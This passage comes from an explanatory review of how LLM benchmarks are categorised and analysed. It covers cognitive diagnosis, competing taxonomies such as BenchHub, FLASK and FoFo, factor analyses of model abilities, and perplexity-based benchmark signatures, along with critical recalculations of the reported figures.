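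The calculation also uses the right and wrong answers of 41 models. For each model and item it forms

x = q ⊙ (a − d) × c,

where q is the item's row in the table, a is the model's list of abilities from 0 to 1, d is the item's difficulty for each ability, and c is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Take three abilities, with a = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), every difficulty at 0.5 and c = 1. If the item needs the first and third, q is (1, 0, 1) and x is (0.4, 0, 0.1). The model's weak second ability has no effect.

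A small neural network turns x into the probability of a correct answer. Its weights cannot be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the prediction. The network learns from the data how abilities combine, so the researchers do not choose between multiplying them and using only the weakest. The learned rule may let a strong ability partly make up for a weak one.

To test the predictions, Zhang and colleagues hid a random tenth of the items in each of three benchmarks and repeated this ten times. They also estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another. New items have no known difficulty, so they all received the same default value. The mean AUROC was above 0.81 within benchmarks and between 0.77 and 0.81 across them, although the abstract gives ranges up to 0.89 and 0.86. With new tables for other subjects, the mean was 0.79 in physics, 0.78 in computer science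 and 0.77 in chemistry.

These figures show that the table helps predict results on unseen items. The comparison with simpler methods is much less informative. Predicting from a model's overall accuracy, or from a single general ability, gives the model the same chance of success on every new item. Neither method can rank the items, so both had an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

The predictions may not depend on each model's own profile. If most models do poorly on number theory, a program could rank the items fairly well for any model based only on which ones involve number theory. Predicting one model's answers from another model's profile would test this. If the AUROC barely fell, the 35 separate estimates would be adding little.

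*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) fixes the rule for combining abilities in advance. It treats each ability as something a model either has or lacks, and assumes that an item requires all the abilities marked for it. A model with all of them succeeds with probability c, and any other model succeeds with probability g, which allows for lucky guesses. If c is 0.9 and g is 0.1, a model that lacks one of three required abilities has the same 10% chance as a model that lacks all three. With yes-or-no abilities, multiplying and taking the weaker give the same answer, so there is no need to choose between 0.54 and 0.6.

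This approach does not separately measure how well each model combines abilities. An item's c is the same for every model, so a model that has the abilities but is unusually bad at combining them will probably look as if it lacks one.

Liu, Xu and Gu applied the method to 2,765 models and 903 of the hardest items in the MATH benchmark. They grouped the items by the meaning of their questions and solutions, which gave 28 abilities and a first version of the table, and then revised the table using the models' answers. The table therefore doesn't depend entirely on an annotator's guess about which abilities an item requires. But each ability's name comes from the original grouping, so it may fit less well after the revision adds or removes items.

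## What happens when the same questions are sorted by different taxonomies?

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that about a hundred grade-school word problems appear in both GSM8K and ToolQA, a benchmark for models that can use software tools. A correct answer to one of them counts as mathematical reasoning in GSM8K and as tool use in ToolQA. The paper also presents BenchHub, a collection of existing benchmarks whose items are all labeled using one taxonomy. Researchers can use it to re-sort a benchmark's questions and see how its apparent contents and the resulting model rankings change.

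### Five schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it classifies | Categories | Several labels per item? | Who assigns them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, by subject | 57 subjects in 4 groups | No | The students who collected the questions, based on the source |
| FLASK | Instructions, by the skills a good answer needs | 12 skills under 4 abilities; also 10 domains and 5 difficulty levels | Three skills, but one domain and one level | GPT-4 |
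| FoFo | Prompts, by line of work and format | 10 domains, 50 subdomains, 248 formats | No | GPT-4 and experts, before GPT-4 wrote the prompts |
| BenchHub | Items from existing benchmarks, by six attributes | 64 subjects in 6 groups, 3 skills, 2 cultural labels; also task, answer format and tool use | Several subjects, but one skill | A small trained classifier for items; a larger model for whole datasets |
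| ADeLe | Items, by how much of each ability they demand | 18 scales from 0 to 5, plus a rating for how hard the answer is to guess | Yes, a rating on every scale | GPT-4o |

Allowing several labels per benchmark can make a catalogue less useful for finding a particular test. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) gives the example of the AI Verify Foundation's catalogue, which sorts whole benchmarks and places BIG-bench, a huge collaborative benchmark, in almost every category. Someone looking for a test of one ability would still have to read through BIG-bench's items.

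ADeLe avoids this problem by using graded labels. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an ADeLe profile as the requirements that a fully competent solver must meet. An item can have a rating for quantitative reasoning but test it little or not at all, because the rating may be 0 or 1.

### One prescription in five schemes

FoFo's prompt about a 55-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure shows how much a question's category depends on the scheme. Its FoFo labels come from Xia and colleagues. The other four placements below are judgements made for this reference, based on each scheme's definitions.

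| Scheme | Placement | Where the layout rules go |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Professional Medicine, in the "other" group, if someone rewrote the prompt as a multiple-choice question about the right drug | Nowhere |
| FLASK | Health; Comprehension, Factuality and Completeness; level 5 | Into Comprehension |
| FoFo | Healthcare, Medical Treatment, Prescription Format | They are the main object of the test |
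| BenchHub | Biomedical engineering, under Technology; knowledge; no particular culture; free-form answer | Nowhere |
| ADeLe | About 4 for the relevant area of knowledge, 3 for comprehension, 0 for spatial reasoning | Partly into comprehension |

Some of these placements are debatable. In FLASK, Harmlessness could reasonably take one of the three places, since a wrong dose could injure the patient. In BenchHub, "reasoning" could reasonably replace "knowledge", because the model has to work out which drugs suit this patient. The answer format that BenchHub records is a type such as multiple choice or free-form, not a layout such as tables or bullet points.

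Suppose a model prescribes suitable drugs at the right doses but lists them in a paragraph instead of the required table. FoFo's rule gives the answer 0. FLASK (Ye et al.) has no skill for format, so the missing table would lower only the Comprehension score, and probably not by much, because the rubric gives 4 out of 5 to an answer that misses minor requirements. The answer could still get 5 for Factuality.

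Suppose a second model produces a perfectly formatted table that includes a dangerous dose. FoFo's judge could well pass this answer, while a FLASK judge should give it a low score for Factuality. The two benchmarks would rank the two models in opposite orders, even though both judges scored correctly.

### Why the categories don't line up

Two taxonomies can use the same name for different abilities. BenchHub's definition of "reasoning" includes everyday inferences from common sense. FLASK, by Ye and colleagues, puts Commonsense Understanding under Background Knowledge, separate from Logical Thinking. A question about what happens to an ice cube in the sun could therefore count as reasoning in BenchHub and background knowledge in FLASK. A model with good common sense and poor logic might look strong at reasoning in BenchHub and weak in FLASK. Such disagreements are common, and Bean and colleagues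 found contested definitions in many of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed.

Taxonomies also put the same subject under different names. Medical questions belong to "Health" in FLASK and "Healthcare" in FoFo, but BenchHub puts them in "biomedical engineering", a category under Technology. A hospital that searched BenchHub's list of categories for "medicine" or "health" would find neither, although the collection has plenty of medical questions.

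Differences in granularity cause another problem. BenchHub has one category for reasoning, while the ten abilities in Kim, Shim and colleagues' *Benchmark Profiling* include deductive, inductive, analogical and several other kinds. Anyone can merge these narrow categories into BenchHub's broad one, but splitting the broad category means relabelling every item. A broad category can also hide gaps. Fang and colleagues found that a domain can look well covered even though most of its studies test a single subskill.

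Finally, two taxonomies may sort questions by different properties. FLASK reuses 57 MMLU questions, each labeled with a subject in MMLU and three skills in FLASK. A question can belong to Professional Law and also require Logical Correctness, so these labels don't conflict.

A person and a language model may label the same material by different criteria. In a check for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a person and a language model each named the same 15 groups of reasoning steps. Their names matched fully for eight groups and partly for six. Where they differed, the person tended to name the content, such as "Calculate physical properties", while the model tended to name the operation, such as "Applying Known Formulas". Both names are accurate, but they would fit different taxonomies, one organized by subject and the other by skill.

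The reused MMLU questions can also move between subjects, since FLASK assigns its own domains. MMLU counts formal logic among the humanities, while FLASK lists logic under Math. Psychology is a social science in MMLU but one of the humanities in FLASK. BenchHub combines humanities and social science, so psychology fits in the same group either way. With the same answers, a model could score higher in humanities than in mathematics under MMLU's labels but not under FLASK's.

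### How BenchHub labels its items

BenchHub combines 54 benchmarks containing about 839,000 items in ten languages, mainly English and Korean. Three of its six dimensions describe a whole dataset: its task, its answer format, and whether it requires external tools. A language model infers these from the dataset's documentation, and people agreed with its first attempts 96.4% of the time.

The other three dimensions describe individual items by subject, skill (knowledge, reasoning, or values and alignment) and cultural specificity (general or local). The instructions classify a question by the knowledge it needs, not the topic it mentions, so a problem about counting apples belongs to mathematics, not food.

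BenchHub uses a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B to label its questions. Its designers had too few labelled questions to cover every combination of categories, so they had GPT-4o make up a question for a given combination and explain why it would fit. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to turn such explanations into labels. This method can cover rare combinations without more labelled questions, but GPT-4o's explanations are probably tidier than real benchmark questions.

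The classifier's accuracy was 0.871 for subject, 0.967 for skill and 0.986 for cultural specificity. These figures come from 307 English and Korean items in seven benchmarks that already had similar categories. The subject test was lenient because a prediction counted as correct if it included the benchmark's own category, even if the classifier also added wrong subjects.

A stricter check used more than 200 items that the classifier had assigned to at least two subjects. An annotator marked wrong and missing labels. The F1 score was 0.835 for the six broad subjects and 0.754 for the narrow ones. In English, the classifier often added "daily life" or "IT" by mistake, which suggests that it sometimes labeled a question by its topic despite the rule about apples.

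Labelling accuracy also depends on the language. A second BenchHub classifier, trained for all ten languages, chose the right narrow subject for 80.4% of translated MMLU questions in Dutch but only 61.4% in Swahili. If a Swahili benchmark and a Dutch one seem to cover different subjects, labelling errors may be part of the reason.

The main classifier can sort questions into categories it was not trained on. The designers invented a subject called "magic", wrote 102 questions about it, and gave the classifier only a description of the new categories. It identified the broad subject in 94.1% of the questions and the correct narrow subject, out of eight, in 82.3%. Magic may be unusually easy to recognise, though. A new subject such as public health, which overlaps with existing ones, would be a harder test.

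### Do 65% of items fall outside their benchmark's subjects?

BenchHub found that 65.1% of English items fall outside the subjects their benchmarks advertise. ToolBench, for example, tests whether a model can use software services, but some of its items require knowledge of past basketball teams. BenchHub concludes that people who choose benchmarks by name miss much material they could use.

Two things could make this figure wrong: errors by the classifier and the way the designers decided what a benchmark advertises.

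A rough calculation shows how much the classifier's errors matter. Let t be the true share of items outside the advertised subjects. If the classifier wrongly moved 12.9% of the remaining items outside and made no errors in the other direction, then

t + 0.129(1 − t) = 0.651,

so t is about 60%. If it made errors only in the other direction, 0.871t would equal 0.651 and t would be about 75%. The first kind of error is probably more common. Most benchmarks advertise only one or a few of the six broad subjects, so a random wrong label usually lands outside them.

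The designers' own simulation fits this. When they replaced 5% of the labels at random, the figure rose to 66.1%, and at 30% it reached about 69%. The simulation shows that random errors raise the figure. Because the original labels already contained some errors, the true share is probably somewhat below 65.1%.

The meaning of "advertised" could matter much more. One researcher read each benchmark's abstract and its description on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and listed every subject these texts supported. If the texts weren't enough, the researcher looked at the full paper and some of the items. A second researcher repeated the work, and the two agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks.

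That agreement counts each benchmark once, but the 65.1% counts each item, so larger benchmarks affect it more. ToolBench, with 77,120 items, and BBQ, a test of social bias with 58,492, make up about 54% of the items in BenchHub's list of English benchmarks. This share is approximate because the list adds up to about 251,000 items, while a chart in the paper gives 183,000. Reclassifying ToolBench alone could change the 65.1% by up to about 31 points. If all of its items had been counted as outside and were instead counted as inside, the figure would fall to about 34%.

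One could reasonably read ToolBench differently, because it is meant to test a skill. A designer who wants to know whether a model can look something up may not care whether the answer concerns basketball or banking. Similarly, BenchHub cites questions about Indian currency and a Chinese spice powder in Natural Questions as hidden coverage of culture, but such questions fit a general question-answering benchmark.

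The 65.1% is therefore decent evidence that searching by item finds material that searching by benchmark name would miss, but much weaker evidence that benchmarks test something other than what their designers described.

Pooling items across benchmarks can also expose a misleading score. The designers trained OLMoE, a small open model, on 2,000 questions from the MATH test set. It then scored 84% on MATH, the highest of five models, but only 22% on mathematics questions pooled from nine benchmarks, where it came fourth.

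### Different mixes behind similar aims

People use Chatbot Arena, MMLU and MixEval to summarise a model's general ability. Chatbot Arena collects users' own prompts and their votes on the answers, while MixEval selects existing benchmark questions that resemble real queries. BenchHub classifies only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena's items as humanities and social science, compared with more than half of the items in both MMLU and MixEval. It classifies less than 0.3% of MixEval's items as being about values.

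The difference is larger between languages. BenchHub classifies 76.1% of KMMLU, a Korean benchmark in the style of MMLU, as STEM, which combines its Science and Technology groups. It also reports that the science and humanities shares of KMMLU are about one percentage point apart. Humanities and social science can together make up at most 23.9%, so science can be at most about 25% and technology must be at least half.

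BenchHub defines STEM somewhat differently from the original MMLU, which puts 22.5% of its questions in that category. BenchHub's Technology category includes medicine and agriculture, while MMLU puts most medical questions in "other". This difference may explain some of the gap between 22.5% and 76.1%, but it can't explain most of it, because more than half of English MMLU is humanities and social science under BenchHub's labels too.

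If a model scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU, it may be weaker in Korean or in engineering. Comparing its scores on the same subject in both benchmarks would help separate these explanations, although the Korean questions could still be harder.

### When the mix decides which model wins

Suppose model A answers 80% of science questions and 60% of humanities questions correctly, and model B answers 70% and 72%. If a benchmark contains only these two subjects and w is the share of science, then

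A's score = 60 + 20w and B's score = 72 − 2w.

| Share of science | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 75.2 | 70.5 |
| 54.5% | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| 30% | 66.0 | 71.4 |

Model A wins on the first benchmark by almost five points and loses on the last by more than five, even though each model's scores in the two subjects stay the same. The lead switches from one model to the other when science makes up six elevenths of the questions, about 54.5%.

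Changing the mix of subjects also reversed the order of two models in BenchHub's tests of 15 open models. BenchHub repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 English items from the same pool, copying the mix of subjects in different benchmarks. With Chatbot Arena's mix, Qwen3-30B beat the larger Qwen3-Next-80B 74.4% to 72.7%. With MixEval's mix, it lost 70.7% to 72.0%. The smaller model was almost ten points better on technology but five points worse on art and sports.

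Of the 105 pairs of models, 29.5% ranked in one order on science and in the opposite order on art and sports. For instance, Qwen3-14B beat Mistral Small 3.2 on science (79.0% to 71.4%) but lost on art and sports (45.8% to 61.1%). A recount from the published scores gives 31 such swaps, but only 14 of them involve a gap of more than four points in both subjects.

Ten of those 14 involve Mistral Small or Mixtral, two Mistral models that did comparatively well on art and sports. A different selection of models could have produced a much higher or lower rate. Classifier errors probably hide some swaps, because they mix the subjects together. When the designers added errors to 30% of the labels, the rate fell to between 15.6% and 18.8%.

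A custom mix of test items can suit a buyer better than a general benchmark, but its name can be misleading too. For a "legal chatbot with advanced reasoning", BenchHub averaged accuracy on three equally weighted sets of English items: law, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B came first and Llama 3 70B came fifth, although Llama had the best law score, at 67.7%. Olmo 3.1 32B came third overall with only 55.1% on law. A law firm that mainly wanted legal knowledge would do better to look at the law score alone.

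The BenchHub paper warns that people could build evaluation sets to produce the ranking they want. A company selling model A from the example would only need a benchmark with more than 54.5% science questions. Fixing the mix before seeing any scores would prevent this. If the company also published the score for each subject, buyers could apply their own weights.

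## Do categories with different names measure different abilities?

A benchmark's mix of subjects can affect which model wins only if the models have different strengths. Qwen3-14B and Mistral Small clearly do, in science and in art and sports. But models that score well in one category usually score well in the others. If every category ranked the models in the same order, a single score would be enough to rank them.

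To find out how many separate abilities lie behind a set of scores, researchers have mostly used factor analysis, a method from psychology.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It treats every score as the result of a few latent factors plus an error. For one model, Kearns writes this as

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of the model's scores, usually rescaled so that 0 is the average of all the models and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The list f gives the model's level on each factor. L contains the loadings, which are how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a confusingly worded question.

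Suppose three benchmarks test algebra, geometry and history, and a single factor influences scores on all three, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations above average on the benchmarks. If its history score is only 0.2 standard deviations above average, the error for history is −0.4.

Researchers can't observe the factor or the loadings, so they infer them from the correlations. If one factor accounts for everything the benchmarks share, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. In this example, the correlations are 0.72 for algebra and geometry, 0.54 for algebra and history, and 0.48 for geometry and history. The squared loading for algebra is therefore 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance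 (how much its scores differ between models) that the factor explains. The shares here are 81% for algebra, 64% for geometry and 36% for history, an average of 60%.

Testing whether one factor is enough takes at least four benchmarks, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.8, as do two history benchmarks, and each mathematics benchmark correlates with each history benchmark at 0.3. With a single factor, each correlation would be the product of two benchmarks' loadings. The product of the two within-subject correlations would then equal the product of two cross-subject correlations that together cover all four benchmarks. But 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64 and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, so these scores need a second factor.

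However, different pairs of factors can fit the same scores equally well. One pair is a mathematics factor and a history factor that correlate at about 0.38. Another is a general factor with a loading of 0.74 on all four benchmarks, plus a second factor with loadings of 0.5 on mathematics and −0.5 on history. Switching between such pairs is called rotation, and researchers usually pick the version that is easiest to interpret. So from identical data, one paper can report two abilities while another reports a general ability plus a relative strength in one subject.

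Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, generates random tables the same size as the real one and keeps only the factors larger than those in the random tables.

### From one factor to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the first such study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning.

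Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, an earlier version of which had the title *IQ Test for LLMs*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors:

- general language understanding
- entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- comprehension of long documents
- truthful generation from instructions
- questions in specialised domains
- social and ethical judgment
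- precision and fidelity
- graduate-level reasoning

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found only one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on that factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% by all three |
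| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | About 85% by all eight |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |

Other recent analyses also find that one factor explains most of the variance in scores. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers economic benchmarks for leading models, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounts for 79.4% of the total. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, although parallel analysis supports keeping up to three.

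These results conflict less than the numbers of factors suggest. The 27 tasks Burnell and colleagues used have an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component explains more than half of the variance. They could have reported a dominant general factor from the same scores. Maimon and colleagues assume that their eight skills are uncorrelated, so anything that helps a model on all 44 tasks has to be spread across several skills.

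Ilić and Gignac (2024) came closest to testing an existing taxonomy. According to Kearns, they used scores from 591 open models and assigned the benchmarks to four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. This division didn't fit the scores acceptably. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor that combined reading and writing with domain knowledge. This is evidence against using those four categories for these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the abilities are inseparable, because the benchmarks weren't designed to separate them.

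### How growth makes unrelated abilities correlate

A dominant factor need not be a single ability. Suppose that algebra and history scores are uncorrelated among models of the same generation. Older models average 40% on both tests and newer models average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each test within each generation. In a sample with equal numbers of older and newer models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.94, because nearly all the variance lies between the generations.

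Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that real models' scores can be correlated without a single ability being the cause. In people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests usually explains 40–60% of the variance. Unlike people, models are built to outperform their predecessors, and their developers train them on overlapping collections of text and optimise them for known benchmarks, all of which can raise correlations. He separates the statistical claim that scores rise and fall together from the causal claim that a single capacity makes them do so.

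The result also depends on which models are in the sample. On four benchmarks, Krakauer finds that the first component explains 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers had begun to specialise in reasoning. The first group has only eight models, however, and the second has four. With four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks measure unrelated abilities, so the drop is weak evidence of a real change. FoFo's correlation with MT-Bench similarly depended on including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

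Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for a dominant dimension in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would be much the same in both worlds.

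Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used data from an index of 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second, which was borderline statistically significant, gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

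Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The models are now old. Many scores were also missing, and the analysis estimated each one from the five most similar entries in the data, which may have made the pattern look more regular than it is.

In the 2023 study, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). These opposite correlations suggest that the two factors reflect different abilities, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the trained models also differed in other ways. Experiments that train or disable one ability, as *Benchmark Profiling* does, test cause and effect more directly.

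### Looking for abilities outside the general factor

Another approach is to measure a general ability, remove its influence statistically, and see whether anything is left. *AGC-Bench* (2026) does this for creativity. Across 83 models and six creative domains, one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. With the influence of fluid reasoning removed, one factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variance.

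So the creativity scores share something that the measure of fluid reasoning doesn't capture. It may be creativity, but it may also be general ability, because no single test measures reasoning perfectly and controlling for an imperfect measure leaves some of that ability in the scores. Controlling for a broad average of other benchmarks would be a stricter test.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular abilities in people. The model has to find the missing piece of an abstract pattern in the first test, search through boxes without repeating a move in the second, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning in the third. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks, so together the three tests mostly reflect general capability.

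The individual tests gave more mixed results. Scores on the picture version of the pattern test were almost unrelated to the general average (a correlation of 0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual patterns, as you would expect if it measured a separate ability. However, the 0.87 correlation is based on six models, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The other two tests correlated at only 0.43 and 0.24 with benchmarks chosen to match them, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

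### Who decides what a factor is called?

Factor analysis produces loadings, and researchers then name each factor by looking at the tests with the highest loadings. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly subjective. Their reasoning factor had high loadings for mathematics and pattern puzzles, as the name suggests, but also for a test of social bias (1.01) and for detecting toxic comments (0.83). Two tests of deductive reasoning had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28.

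Two of the 29 models also account for about 78% of the variance on the reasoning factor, as recalculated from the published scores. These are the largest versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, and the next-highest model scored 1.04. Anything else that set these two apart from the other 27, such as their training data, could therefore have been labeled "reasoning". The three-factor model also fit the data poorly overall, scoring 0.70 on an index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A second method that works better with small samples produced a similar grouping, but it used the same 29 models.

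Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose names for each factor based on summaries of its main tasks. Some names fit well. For example, reading and summarising tasks dominate the long-document factor, with loadings of about 0.8 or more. The name "Social and ethical judgment" has weaker support. That factor's strongest positive loadings are 0.38 for detecting toxic comments, which means it explains only 14% of the variance on that task, and 0.33 for MMLU, which is mostly not about ethics.

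A factor's name can also be a poor guide to which tasks it includes. GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, loads more heavily on "specialised domain questions", the factor that also includes medical exams, than on "precision and fidelity", even though the latter's description includes quantitative precision. MNLI and QNLI, which both test whether one sentence follows from another, belong to different factors.

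The eight factors are fairly stable. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, every factor reappeared with little change, and removing any one task hardly mattered. This makes the factors less likely to be accidents of the sample, but a stable factor can still have the wrong name. The eight skills also didn't predict human preferences better than a plain average of the task scores. Across 13 models, the average skill score correlated at 0.73 with Chatbot Arena ratings, and the average task score at about 0.86.

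### What Kearns corrects

Kearns's warning that an apparent ability may really reflect model size applies to the earlier factor models, which left size out. People have no parameter count, so psychologists never needed to include one. Kearns lets size influence each ability:

f = w log(n) + ε.

Here n is the model's number of parameters, w is how much each ability rises with size, and ε is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. A model can now be better at reasoning than expected for its size.

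Kearns's second change is to relate ability to score with an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Ordinary factor analysis uses a straight line, which assumes that the same gain in ability always adds the same number of points. But a score can't go above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it rarely stays far below the level of guessing.

He also keeps the error term e, which principal component analysis leaves out. Without that term, a benchmark's odd wording or answer format counts as part of the models' abilities.

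Kearns tested these ideas on 4,395 open language models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. In his own factor model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. He concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for the size of the language models.

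His results suggest that the split comes more from the S-shaped curve than from model size, since a version with the curve but without size also split the dominant factor, into shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The factors in the full model still correlate with size. When he removed the effect of size from the raw scores, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Parameter count therefore explains part of the common pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the rest may come from the amount and quality of training data, which parameter count doesn't measure.

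The split doesn't prove there are two independent abilities either, because Kearns allows his factors to correlate. That may be why *One Capability or Many?* reports that a similar transformation of the scores makes the first principal component larger.

Kearns also tested whether the abilities in his model predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask about working out when someone was free. His model describes the relationship between size, ability and scores more sensibly, but Kearns has not yet shown that it predicts scores better.

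### Benchmark families and question formats

Some correlations between benchmark scores may have little to do with ability. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, tested 32 models on 89 benchmarks, counting each MMLU subject and each BIG-Bench Hard task as a separate benchmark. Scores on almost all pairs of benchmarks correlated highly, whether or not the two belonged to the same category. The correlations were highest, at around 0.8, between benchmarks from the same family or with the same question format. MMLU history scores correlated more strongly with MMLU chemistry scores than with scores on another history benchmark.

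Wu and colleagues suggest several causes. Developers may train models on a particular style of question. If one part of a benchmark family has leaked into the training text, the other parts probably have too. All the questions also require reading and following instructions.

Their data can't separate the effect of family from that of format. Every benchmark in their multiple-choice group comes from MMLU, and every one in their true-or-false group comes from BIG-Bench Hard. The pattern test that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted gives cleaner evidence about format, because the same text puzzles appeared both with eight options and with a blank for the answer:

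| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models with options and first without them. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models differently on abstract reasoning simply because one provides options.

### Benchmark signatures, step by step

Because scores correlate so widely, Wu and colleagues use another method to compare benchmarks. For each benchmark, they look for ordinary text that higher-scoring models predict better than lower-scoring models do.

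First, they took about 17 million positions in RedPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. At each position, a model reads up to 30 preceding words and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by that probability, so a token with a 25% probability has a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity suggests that the model has learned from similar text.

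Next, for each benchmark, they compared the 32 models' perplexities at every position with their scores. They kept the 1% of positions where low perplexity went most closely with high scores and the 1% where the relationship was most strongly reversed. From these roughly 340,000 candidates, they built a regression that predicts the benchmark score, adding one position at a time until adding another didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The roughly 30 positions in the final regression are the benchmark's signature.

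To compare two benchmarks, they first rescaled each model's perplexities, because weak models have high perplexity nearly everywhere. They then averaged the rescaled perplexities over each benchmark's signature and calculated how similarly the two averages rank the 32 models.

Signatures separated the categories better than scores did. The average correlation between signatures was 0.285 for benchmarks with the same function, such as mathematics or logic, and 0.105 for benchmarks with different functions. The correlation between mathematics and logic benchmarks was 0.21. Whether benchmarks shared a family or format made almost no difference.

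Part of this improvement probably comes from the rescaling, which removes much of the effect of a model's overall strength. That effect makes raw scores correlate, and the raw scores were not adjusted for it. Subtracting each model's average score from its raw scores before comparing benchmarks would have been a fairer test.

Even 0.285 is a weak correlation for benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, and it is an average over categories that differ widely. Signatures overlapped significantly more within reasoning, science and engineering, and social science than across categories. For medicine, business and language there was no clear difference. Within the humanities and world knowledge, signatures overlapped significantly less than they did across categories. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of cultures and periods these questions cover. The low overlap is a reason not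 to treat a single humanities score as a measure of one ability.

Coding was largely unrelated to the other abilities, except for a moderate link to noticing what is missing from a text. Wu and colleagues suggest that coding depends on specialised training text, such as public code repositories. But their only coding benchmark is MBPP, so the result may not extend beyond short Python programs.

### Two readings of overlap

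Wu and colleagues offer two interpretations of the overlap between benchmarks. One is that the benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and the abilities themselves depend on each other. Mathematics requires logic, for example, so benchmarks for the two should overlap. The other is that the benchmarks are "leaky" and also test skills outside their stated purpose. A logic test with long, complicated instructions partly measures whether a model follows instructions.

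In the first case, the categories are sound and better questions won't remove the overlap, but in the second, rewriting the questions should reduce it.

One finding seems to favour the second reading. Instruction following overlapped with logic more than some benchmarks with the same function did with each other. But IFEval is the only benchmark for instruction following, and the logic group includes MMLU's Logical Fallacies, where many questions had lost their instructions. A more direct check would be to give the same models the same logic problems with simpler instructions. If the overlap with IFEval shrank, that would mean the overlap came from the wording.

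### Thirty predictors and 32 models

A regression with about 30 predictors can match the scores of 32 models almost perfectly even if the predictors are meaningless, particularly when they are chosen from 340,000 candidates. Some of the chosen text suggests the predictors may be meaningless here. One position in the coding signature comes from notes on Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and one in the logic signature comes from a program that handles genetic code.

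Wu and colleagues ran several checks for overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the sample. They left out one model at a time and predicted its scores on 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The average error was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for guessing the average score. For two further models that had not been used to choose the positions, the errors were 6.8 and 7.2 points. The signatures therefore help predict how well a model will do.

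However, that information could mostly reflect how strong a model is overall. The sample ranges from GPT-2, released in 2019, to models from 2025 with up to 27 billion parameters, so any text that separates old models from new ones would predict scores on almost any benchmark.

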